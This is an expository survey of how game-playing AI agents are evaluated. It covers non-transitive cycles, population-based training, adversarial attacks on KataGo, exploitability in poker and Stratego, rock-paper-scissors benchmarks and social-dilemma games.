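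"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" predicts that cycles are most common at middling skill. Near perfect play there are few good styles, so skill decides most games. There are also few ways to play badly enough to lose to everyone. Plotted with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, a game is therefore shaped like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle.

Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width by Nash clustering, which sorts strategies (here, deterministic policies) into layers. The procedure finds a Nash equilibrium among all the strategies and puts the ones used in that equilibrium into the first layer. It then removes them and repeats the process on the rest until no strategies remain.

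A game could have five strategies, where A beats all the others and E loses to all the others. Among the other three, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B.

| Strategies remaining | Equilibrium | Cluster | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | always A | A | 1 |
| B, C, D, E | B, C and D, one-third each | B, C, D | 3 |
| E | always E | E | 1 |

Clusters of sizes 1, 3 and 1 form a small spinning top. Rock-paper-scissors has a single cluster of three, and a game with no cycles or draws has one strategy in each cluster.

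With larger sets of strategies, the clusters are ordered less strictly than in this example. A single strategy from a later cluster may beat one from an earlier cluster, although no cluster loses to a later one if each side can choose its best mix of strategies. A cluster's size is also an imperfect measure of cycling. When there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across strategies, so two strategies that always draw with each other and beat everything else share a cluster even though there is no cycle between them.

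### Why some cycles are astronomically long

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that many ordinary games contain enormous cycles. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits through their moves while both can still win or lose. For any pattern of wins and losses, such a game contains a set of 2^n strategies, rounded down to a whole number, that produce that pattern when played against one another.

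The proof constructs them. Every strategy has an identity number and a copy of the same table, which lists who should beat whom. Each strategy encodes its number in its opening moves and works out its opponent's number from the opponent's moves. Both then look up the result in the table and play to produce it, with one losing on purpose if necessary. If the table describes a cycle, the strategies form that cycle.

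In tic-tac-toe, each player can send the other 5.58 bits of information through their moves before the result is settled, which is enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by the order in which they fill half the board, and can still lose at any time by resigning. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the first move settles the result, so the players can't send any information.

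This doesn't show that cycles matter in practice. Nobody trying to win at Go would announce an identity number and then resign because a table assigned them a loss, and Czarnecki and colleagues agree that people are unlikely to play these strategies. The theorem also works for any table, so it guarantees that tic-tac-toe has 47 strategies in a perfect order from best to worst. Whether cycles affect a ranking or a training run depends on which strategies the players use.

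### What nine sampled games looked like

Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so Czarnecki and colleagues had to work with samples. For each of eight small board games, including Connect Four, Hex on a 3-by-3 board and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, they assembled about 1,000 agents from standard search programs. They varied how far ahead the programs searched, gave each version 50 random seeds so that its copies would play differently, and added programs designed to lose. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar.

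All nine games had the spinning-top shape, but some games studied mainly by game theorists did not. One of these is Blotto, in which each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and tries to outnumber the opponent on as many fields as possible. Blotto's clusters kept growing as play approached the best level, because a strong player has to mix many different arrangements to stay unpredictable.

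The way agents were sampled helped produce these shapes. The programs designed to lose supplied the narrow lower end. In the smallest games, the random seed has no effect on a program that searches to the end of the game, so its 50 copies play identically and count as one agent. The sample would therefore contain few distinct agents near perfect play, regardless of the game's structure.

The StarCraft sample is even less controlled, as Czarnecki and colleagues warn. AlphaStar's later agents trained to beat the earlier ones, which could not adapt in response. The early agents therefore look as if they were designed to lose, although they were trained to win. A more even sample of StarCraft strategies might have no narrow lower end.

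Testing only similar agents can also hide cycles. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) finds on theoretical grounds that populations of similar agents should be highly transitive on average. Ten slightly different versions of one program may therefore form a clear ranking in a game where ten unrelated programs would not.

### Why training needs a population of opponents

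An agent that trains only against its latest version can get stuck in a cycle. In the five-strategy example, suppose the agent currently plays B. It learns D, which beats B, then C, which beats D, and then returns to B, which beats C. Each new version beats the one before, so the training record shows steady success even though the agent is repeating the same three strategies.

Training against B, C and D together prevents this, because only A beats all three. More generally, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a population contains a whole Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member belongs to a higher cluster.

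The researchers tested the idea on their sampled games with a deliberately cautious learner. It started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Populations above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost always reached the best strategy. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no size was enough in an artificial game made entirely of cycles.

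AlphaStar's training league applied the same principle on a much larger scale. Its agents played against past and current members of the league, and special agents called exploiters searched for weaknesses. Bertrand and colleagues report that AlphaStar's designers had found plain self-play more prone to forgetting in StarCraft.

Starting with a stronger agent can reduce the number of opponents needed. If the spinning-top picture is right, an agent that begins by imitating skilled people, or that searches ahead before each move, starts in the narrower upper part. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this to explain why simpler training schemes have worked in some games. But nobody can measure the critical size in a large game beforehand, because that would require exploring the whole game tree.

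### Cycles in human chess and xiangqi

Human games avoid some of the problems of a sample of search programs. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analyzed more than a billion records from two chess sites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They again found a spinning-top shape, with the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700.

To count cycles, they made a table with a 1 wherever the row's player beats the column's and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by itself twice gives a table whose diagonal counts the three-step cycles through each player. In the five-strategy example, B, C and D each get 1, and A and E get 0.

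The "players" in the table were rating bands, though. Each band averages the results of many people with different styles, so a cycle among three bands is weak evidence that three particular styles counter one another. Neighbouring bands are also almost equally strong, so a little noise can reverse the result between them.

Another problem is that some pairs of bands had no games against each other. Sanjaya and colleagues filled these gaps with Elo predictions, which can't produce a cycle on their own. The gaps are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players. The number of cycles peaked at the ratings where most players were. They suggest that people get stuck at those ratings because they face so many counter-strategies, but part of the peak may exist because there were more data there.

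Bertrand and colleagues studied pairs of individual players instead. Their chess data covered more than 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Once they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. Professional StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs who had played more than 200 games.

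This suggests that some apparent cycles in chess disappear when each pair of players plays enough games. That is consistent with the spinning-top model, which predicts few cycles among elite players. The method also extracts only the dominant pattern, so it may miss smaller cycles.

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the rating-band method to over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found most of the cycling at middling ratings. They also reported a cycle among three versions of a program saved during self-play, with win rates of 62, 54 and 63 per cent over at least 100 games per pair. Two equal players could easily produce a 54 per cent result over 100 games, so that result is weak evidence that one version beats the other.

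The comparison of training methods is more persuasive. JiangJun trains against a population of its earlier versions, choosing opponents in the proportions of a Nash equilibrium. An attacker trained to beat JiangJun won 8.41 per cent of games, while one trained to beat a program that had learned by ordinary self-play won 25.53 per cent. Both figures may understate how exploitable the programs are, since a better attacker might have won more.

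### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, such attackers have been far more successful. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays much better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained only to beat it. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used the copy's neural network to predict its replies.

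An adversarial program that amateurs could beat won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring before KataGo detected the threat. The attack still worked when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

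Researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring of stones, but the results also form a cycle, in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Unlike the cycles of 2^1000 strategies, this one matters in practice. Ordinary matches between strong programs would probably not have revealed it, because strong programs would not normally play that way.

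In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from ring positions. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in alternation for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

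| Defence | New attack | Positions considered by the defender per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, late 2023 | trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, late 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
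| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo plays at a superhuman level even when it examines only 64 positions per move, so the defenders were strong in the ordinary sense. The attacks also needed relatively little computing power. The two-stone trick took 6 per cent of what was used to train its victim, and the separately trained attacker in the table took less than 5 per cent.

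With the defences, KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and it nearly defeated one of the new ones when it looked at more positions. But after nine rounds the defender still hadn't learned a general defence against the ring. It beat all the earlier attackers in the series but lost to new versions of the ring that a person would find no harder to handle than the old ones.

The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness isn't specific to the type of network KataGo uses. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way never exposes a shared mistake. They suggest training against a population of opponents, but they didn't test whether this would protect a Go program.

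A win record against ordinary opponents does not test an agent's worst-case play, even if the agent is superhuman. To test it, researchers can freeze the agent, train an attacker against it, and report the attacker's win rate and how much compute the attacker used. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better attacker may still succeed.

### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

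A benchmark can also include worst-case performance in its score. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues have agents play matches of 1,000 rounds against 43 programs, most of them from competitions held in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and another that takes its moves from the digits of pi. The best predict the opponent's next move while trying to stay unpredictable.

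As in matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy is to play at random, but random play wins only as much as it loses on average, even against the program that always plays rock. An agent that tries to win more has to exploit patterns in its opponent's play, which creates patterns the opponent can exploit. Lanctot and colleagues therefore score an agent by its average result against the 43 programs minus its average loss to the program that does best against it.

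| Player | Average result per match | Loss to its worst opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained on the 43 programs and a fellow learner | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

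The loss for random play comes from measurement noise, since its true exploitability is zero. For other players, the subtraction is too small. Lanctot and colleagues trained learners specifically to beat each of the 43 programs, and the strongest opponent already in the pool had exposed only about three-quarters as much weakness, on average, as these learners did.

Standard reinforcement learning agents that trained only against another learner of the same kind scored 8.1 at best. The most successful of them played almost randomly, so they were hard to beat but won nothing from weak opponents. PopRL did much better by training against the whole pool, but it was also tested against that pool. A related agent won about 220 points per match against the programs it had trained on, but only 120 to 130 against ten programs left out of its training.

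One round of rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, but this version produces a clear ranking because most of the 43 opponents have habits that a good player can detect. If all 43 played at random, the benchmark couldn't distinguish stronger players from weaker ones.

### Language models at rock-paper-scissors

Chinchilla was not trained on rock-paper-scissors. It predicted the opponent's next move from the history of play, and the software played the move that beats the predicted one. The largest version would have come fourth among the competition programs, while the smallest scored −212.9. Always countering the most likely move is a pattern that an opponent can exploit, which helps explain the large model's loss of 45.8 to the opponent it did worst against.

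*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) had people and language models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of several bots from a set of 15. Players gained 3 points for a win and lost 1 for a loss, so this version was not strictly zero-sum. The study then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to find short programs that reproduce the players' choices. Those programs suggested that frontier language models use more sophisticated models of their opponents than people do.

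*String Seed of Thought* (2025) focuses on making a model hard to exploit. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, so the paper's prompt tells the model to write a random string first and derive its move from that. With this method, a model played about evenly against ten strong programs that could see the full history of moves. The model couldn't see that history, so the test didn't measure its ability to exploit opponents.

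*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) uses a pool of much simpler opponents. Most play each move with a fixed probability, such as rock half the time, while others react to previous moves. A model can exploit the fixed-probability opponents by counting their past moves, but counting can fail against those that react. Results against both kinds can therefore show whether the model has noticed the order of moves as well as their frequency.

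### What skill-ordered and cyclic games are good for

A game in which skill largely determines who beats whom is good for tracking progress. Researchers can rank a new agent fairly well by testing it against a few opponents of different strengths, and an agent that beats its predecessor has probably improved. Chess seems to work this way among strong human players. Before relying on ratings, researchers can recalculate them with some of the pairings left out. If the players' ranking changes by more than chance would explain, the table of results for every pair is more informative than the ratings.

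A strongly cyclic game is better for testing whether an agent can work out an opponent's strategy and adapt without becoming predictable. It is also a demanding test of a training method, because a method that only learns to beat its latest opponent will visibly cycle through the same strategies. There is little point in naming a single best player in such a game. It is more useful to report the average result, the worst result and the list of opponents, and to keep some opponents out of training so that an agent can't just memorise how to beat them all.

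## Poker, Stratego and other games with hidden information

In rock-paper-scissors, a player has to be unpredictable because both sides choose at once. Poker players take turns, but they also have to be unpredictable, because each holds cards that the other can't see, and always betting the same way with the same cards would reveal them.

### Why good play includes bluffing

Suppose Ann and Ben have each put one chip into a pot. Ann is equally likely to get a card that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only she can see it. She can check, in which case the better card takes the pot, or bet two more chips. If she bets, Ben can call by matching her two chips, or fold and give up the pot.

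If Ann bets only with the winning card, Ben should fold whenever she bets. She then takes the two-chip pot half the time, an average of 1 chip a hand. If she bets with both cards, Ben should always call. She gains 4 chips with the winning card (the pot plus Ben's two) and loses 2 with the losing one, which also averages 1. But if she bets with every winning card and bluffs with half of her losing ones, she averages 1.5 chips whatever Ben does. Calling gains him 4 chips against a bluff and loses him 2 against a winning card, but she has the winning card twice as often as she bluffs, so on average he gains nothing by calling.

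Suppose Ben replies as well as he can. Betting the winning card is then worth 2 chips to Ann if she never bluffs and 4 if she always does. The value of the bet therefore depends on what she would have done with a card she doesn't hold. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main difference from chess and Go, where a good move is one that leads to the most valuable position.

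### Why chess-style search doesn't carry over

A chess program looks ahead from the current position, estimates the value of the positions it could reach, and picks the best move. Ann can't use this method to decide whether to bluff Ben in poker, because the value of a bluff depends on how often Ben calls, which depends on how often she bluffs. If a program assumes that Ben usually folds, it will bluff every time, and Ben can beat it by always calling. A search for the single best move also never produces an answer such as "bluff half the time".

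Successful poker programs got around this by planning for every hand that each player might hold, given the betting so far. They often used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which *PokerSkill* (2026) credits with transforming poker AI. For each action in every situation a player can face, CFR keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more that action would have earned than the strategy did. In a common version, the next strategy chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets.

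For example, a player who throws rock against paper loses 1 point. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability one-third and scissors with probability two-thirds. The player's strategy keeps changing, but in a two-player zero-sum game its average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium.

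Planning for every hand is feasible in Texas hold'em because a player's two private cards can form only 1,326 hands. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, and opponents learn what a piece is only when it fights. Sokota and colleagues explain that the poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which rules them out for Stratego.

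Their own Stratego program, Ataraxos, uses a neural network to predict the opponent's pieces and produce a sample of plausible boards. It plays out each candidate move on those boards, then shifts its usual move probabilities towards the moves that did well, with a penalty for shifting them too far. This search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, search lowered the rating to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that search without the penalty exploited quirks in its simulated opponent that other opponents didn't share.

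### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability measures how much an opponent could win by knowing a player's strategy, though not their hidden cards. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies, π₁ for the first seat and π₂ for the second:

expl(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

J is the first player's expected return. The maximum is over every policy π₁′ that an opponent could use in the first seat, and the minimum is over every policy π₂′ in the second. Averaging over the two seats cancels any advantage of moving first. If the result is zero, the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

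If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points a round. No other reply does better, since always choosing rock breaks even and always choosing scissors loses 0.25. When both players use the rock-heavy strategy, the formula gives ½ [0.25 − (−0.25)] = 0.25.

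Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, this player wins, loses and draws a third of the rounds each, as a perfect player would, so even a million rounds would not reveal the weakness. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, this player would even look better than a perfect one, because the equilibrium strategy only breaks even.

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only by finding the best reply in every situation the game allows, including those that never come up in a match. If the game is too large for this, they can train an attacker, as they did against Go programs, but the attacker's winnings give only a lower limit on exploitability.

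### Small games and full-sized ones

Researchers often measure exploitability in very small versions of poker. Kuhn poker has a three-card deck, one card per player and one round of betting. Leduc poker has a six-card deck and two rounds of betting, with a shared card revealed between them. A player can face fewer than a thousand situations in Leduc, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

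Rudolph and colleagues consider small games such as Leduc poker a poor guide to large ones. An agent in Leduc keeps returning to the same few situations, and it scores well only if it chooses each action with almost exactly the right probability. In a large game, it needs to make reasonably good decisions in situations that it has mostly never seen. A method could easily be better at one of these tasks than at the other.

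Full-sized games test the ability that usually matters to researchers, but only against the opponents researchers can find. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) explains that top poker professionals are hard to recruit because their pay has to match what they could earn at high-stakes tables. The main competition between poker programs offered an alternative to recruiting professionals, but it ended in 2018.

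Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of opponents, and strategies can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wins over one program are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do against another. For example, *PokerSkill* reports that GTO Wizard's program beat a bot called Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet that poker players use as a unit) per hand, give or take 41. This is a large margin, but it doesn't limit how much a third program could win from GTO Wizard's.

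### An exact test in larger games

Rudolph and colleagues looked for games between these extremes and wrote software that calculates exploitability exactly in five of them, typically in 30 to 90 seconds. In the table, a "situation" is everything a player has seen and done so far. The last column gives the first player's average result under equilibrium play, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

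| Game | Hidden information | Possible states | Situations | First player's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | opponent's dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3-by-3 board | opponent's moves | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | opponent's moves | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | opponent's moves | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
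| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | opponent's moves | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In the dark and phantom games, a player who picks an occupied cell has to choose again. In the abrupt versions, that player loses the turn, which greatly changes the first player's advantage.

The purpose was to test the common belief that policy-gradient methods fail in games with hidden information because simple self-play can cycle through strategies without settling. These methods raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The best known is PPO, the basis of the MAPPO method used in StarCraft. CFR was the standard method for games small enough to solve with a table of situations, so many researchers tried to adapt it and similar algorithms to neural networks. As late as 2024, *A Policy-Gradient Approach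 to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar) described sound methods as relying on the kind of values that CFR uses, which don't fit policy gradients. The paper then gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method could approach a modified form of equilibrium in such games.

PPO had appeared in earlier papers mainly as a method that lost. Rudolph and colleagues suspected poor tuning, since researchers who expect a method to fail have little reason to look hard for settings that make it work. The small games had also produced a clue in the other direction. A policy-gradient method called magnetic mirror descent (MMD) had matched CFR in them. At each step, it picks the policy π that maximises

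E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

Here E[q(A)] is the expected value of an action A chosen by π, and KL measures how far one policy is from another. The first penalty keeps π close to a reference policy ρ, such as one that chooses at random, so the agent stays unpredictable. The second keeps π close to the previous policy π_old, so the agent doesn't switch abruptly from rock to paper to scissors. The numbers α and η set the strength of the penalties. PPO has similar features, so Rudolph and colleagues asked whether it would also work with the right settings.

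They compared three general methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and MMD) with four specialised ones. NFSP learns the best reply to the average of its past policies. PSRO learns the best reply to an equilibrium mixture of past policies. ESCHER adapts CFR to neural networks, and R-NaD is the method behind DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three training runs each, then ran the best five settings ten more times from new random starting points. In total, they did 5,250 runs for tuning and 1,750 for the final comparison.

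None of the specialised methods outperformed the general ones. ESCHER did poorly in every game and PSRO in most. NFSP and R-NaD occasionally matched the general methods but usually did worse. The three general methods performed about equally well, and matches between the trained agents produced similar results.

This is good evidence that the field dismissed simple methods too early, but the ranking is not final. Four of the five games closely resemble one another. The study used only one algorithm each to represent fictitious play (NFSP), double oracle (PSRO) and CFR (ESCHER), although dozens of variants exist. Training stopped after 10 million steps, when early tests suggested that every method was still improving. The general methods also started with a randomness setting that earlier work had found to suit such games, which may have given them an advantage. Rudolph and colleagues tuned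 the specialised methods themselves and expected them to lose, so they published all 7,000 runs for others to check.

Results in larger games are consistent with this. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Nobody calculated its exploitability, so the evidence is its wins against people, but the game is much closer in scale to StarCraft than to tic-tac-toe.

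### From limit poker to Stratego

The best-known results in poker and Stratego rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Year | Program | Game | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Cepheus | two-player limit hold'em | a bound on exploitability, close to zero |
| 2017 | DeepStack and Libratus | two-player no-limit hold'em | wins against professionals |
| 2019 | Pluribus | multiplayer no-limit hold'em | wins against professionals |
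| 2022 | DeepNash | Stratego | 42 wins in 50 games against online players |
| 2025 | Ataraxos | Stratego | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against a four-time world champion |

Only Cepheus has a guaranteed limit on how much an opponent can win from it on average. It plays limit hold'em, which fixes the size of bets and the number of raises, as *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) explains, so the game is small enough for a very precise solution. Pinheiro (2026), in *Poker AI*, calls the game "essentially solved". The word "essentially" is needed because Cepheus can still be exploited for about a thousandth of a big blind per hand, though at that rate even a perfect opponent would take a very long time to show a profit.

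No-limit players can bet any amount up to all their chips, which makes the game far larger than limit poker. A program lost to professionals at no-limit poker in 2015, but Libratus beat some of the best in 2017. Noam Brown, one of its creators, recalled in an interview quoted by *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that the margin shocked the poker community. Such a win shows that a program is stronger than those professionals were at the time, but not how close its play is to equilibrium.

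Pluribus extended this success to games with more than two players. There, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average, because the choices of two opponents can together hurt that player. Wins against strong players are therefore useful evidence of a program's strength even when its exploitability can be calculated, since a program that plays a perfect equilibrium could still do badly.

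DeepNash shows how much the choice of human opponents matters. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, which learned without search, as the first AI to play Stratego at the level of human experts. It ranked third on Gravon, an online games site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. Sokota and colleagues built the rival program, but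 the small ranking and the nine losses are documented. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

Ataraxos faced harder conditions against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who played it 20 times over three weeks. He knew that it would not adapt to him and earned $100 for each win, so he had the time and a reason to find a weakness. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, a score of 85 per cent with draws counted as half a win. If the players were equal and the games independent, the chance of it winning at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn would be about 1 in 3,900. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. *Nature* published the results on 30 September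 2026 (Zewe 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

It is fair to call this superhuman play, but twenty games against one expert test for flaws much less thoroughly than the computer-trained attackers that beat KataGo. Existing Stratego bots don't help find flaws either, because Ataraxos beat each of five in at least 97 of 100 games. Sokota and colleagues call those bots useful only as a sanity check.

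Stratego has become much more practical for research. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### Repeating deals to reduce luck

Matches are also a noisy way to compare players, because a weak player with good cards can beat a strong one. Suppose a program's true advantage is 0.05 big blinds per hand, and its results have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand. The standard error of its average result after N hands is 10/√N, so it takes 160,000 hands to reduce the error to 0.025, half the advantage.

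Duplicate deals remove some of the luck by having the players replay the same cards with their seats swapped. Suppose program A gets a pair of aces against program B's pair of kings and wins 60 chips. In the replay, B has the aces but wins only 40 chips. Across both hands, A is 20 chips ahead, and the difference comes from how the programs played the cards. If duplicates halved the standard deviation in the previous example, 40,000 hands would be enough.

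People remember a deal they have already played, while programs can replay it with no memory of the first time, so a match against people needs two of them at separate tables, one with the cards that the program holds at the other table. Replaying deals this way doesn't remove all the luck, because a player who mixes strategies may bluff with a hand the first time and fold it the second.

Swapping seats also helps when the sides are unequal. In the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, one player with a larger hand, the landlord, competes against a team of two peasants. Sokota and colleagues built another version of Ataraxos for this game and tested it against PerfectDou, the previous best program, on 10,000 duplicated deals. It won by an average of 0.199 points, with a standard error of 0.015. Since each program played both roles on the same cards, neither the deal nor the landlord's advantage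 explains the result.

Luck in Stratego comes from the players' secret arrangements and random choices, not from a shuffled deck that can be replayed, so the main way to reduce its effect is to play more games. In Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side, Ataraxos without search won 26, lost 21 and drew 3 of its 50 games against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player. A player no better than Niemeijer would win at least 26 of the 47 decisive games about 28 per cent of the time. Over four such series against three leading players, using search only in the last series, Ataraxos won 122 games and lost 64, which is very unlikely to be luck.

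## Social dilemmas and negotiation: games in which interests partly conflict

Ataraxos could prove its strength at Stratego by winning, because one player's win in that game is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, both players can do well or badly together, so counting wins can rank agents in the wrong order. The prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, is an example. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

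Suppose players meet for ten rounds and each uses one of three strategies. One always cooperates, another always defects, and "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

| Your strategy | Your score against always cooperate | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
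| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

A player who always defects never loses a match, beating an unconditional cooperator 50–0 and tit for tat 14–9. Tit for tat can only draw or finish slightly behind. Yet a lone defector in a group of tit-for-tat players gets 14 points a match, while the others get 30 when they play each other. A group of defectors averages 10 points a match, a third of what a group of cooperators earns.

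The best strategy also depends on the other players. Always defecting scores highest among unconditional cooperators and, by a single point, among other defectors, but it does very badly among players who retaliate. You can therefore learn little from an agent's score in such a game unless you also know who its partners were.

### Choosing games by the order of their payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma is one of many two-player games with two actions each. Robinson and Goforth classified these games in 2005 by the order in which each player ranks the four possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to count them. Without ties, each player can rank the outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Many of these differ only in the names of the actions, and removing such duplicates leaves 144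 games. If games that differ only by swapping the players' roles also count as duplicates, 78 remain. This is more than half of 144 because swapping the roles leaves 12 of the games unchanged.

Four famous games are among those 12, so one player's ranking is enough to describe each. "Cooperate" means hunting the stag in the stag hunt, swerving in chicken, and going to the other person's favourite event in the battle of the sexes.

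| Game | Both cooperate | Only you cooperate | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

If you swap ranks 3 and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, you get the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates, so the problem is trust. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate will hunt hare instead.

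Swapping the ranks 1 and 2 instead gives chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Mutual defection is now the worst outcome for both, so each wants to do the opposite of the other. In the battle of the sexes, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about where to go. Each of the two equilibria favours a different partner, and over many evenings the obvious solution is to take turns.

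An agent can be good at one of these problems and poor at another, which is a reason to sample from the whole list. *TMGBench* (2024) tests language models on all 144 games because earlier studies had mostly used a few well-known ones. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* sorts them into six families by how many steps of reasoning about the opponent a player needs to reach an equilibrium, so a researcher could take a few from each family.

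The classification leaves out the size of the payoffs, which can matter a great deal when a game repeats. If a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma got 10 points instead of 5, the order of the payoffs would stay the same. But two players who took turns exploiting each other would then average 5 points each per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

### Success that did not carry over

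Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that language models did particularly well in games like the prisoner's dilemma and poorly in games that require coordination. In the main comparison, described in the study's preprint (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played ten rounds of each of 144 games with one another and with copies of themselves, choosing between options labelled only F and J. Of the 1,224 resulting matches, 63 were in the prisoner's dilemma family and 396 were in the family that includes the battle of the sexes.

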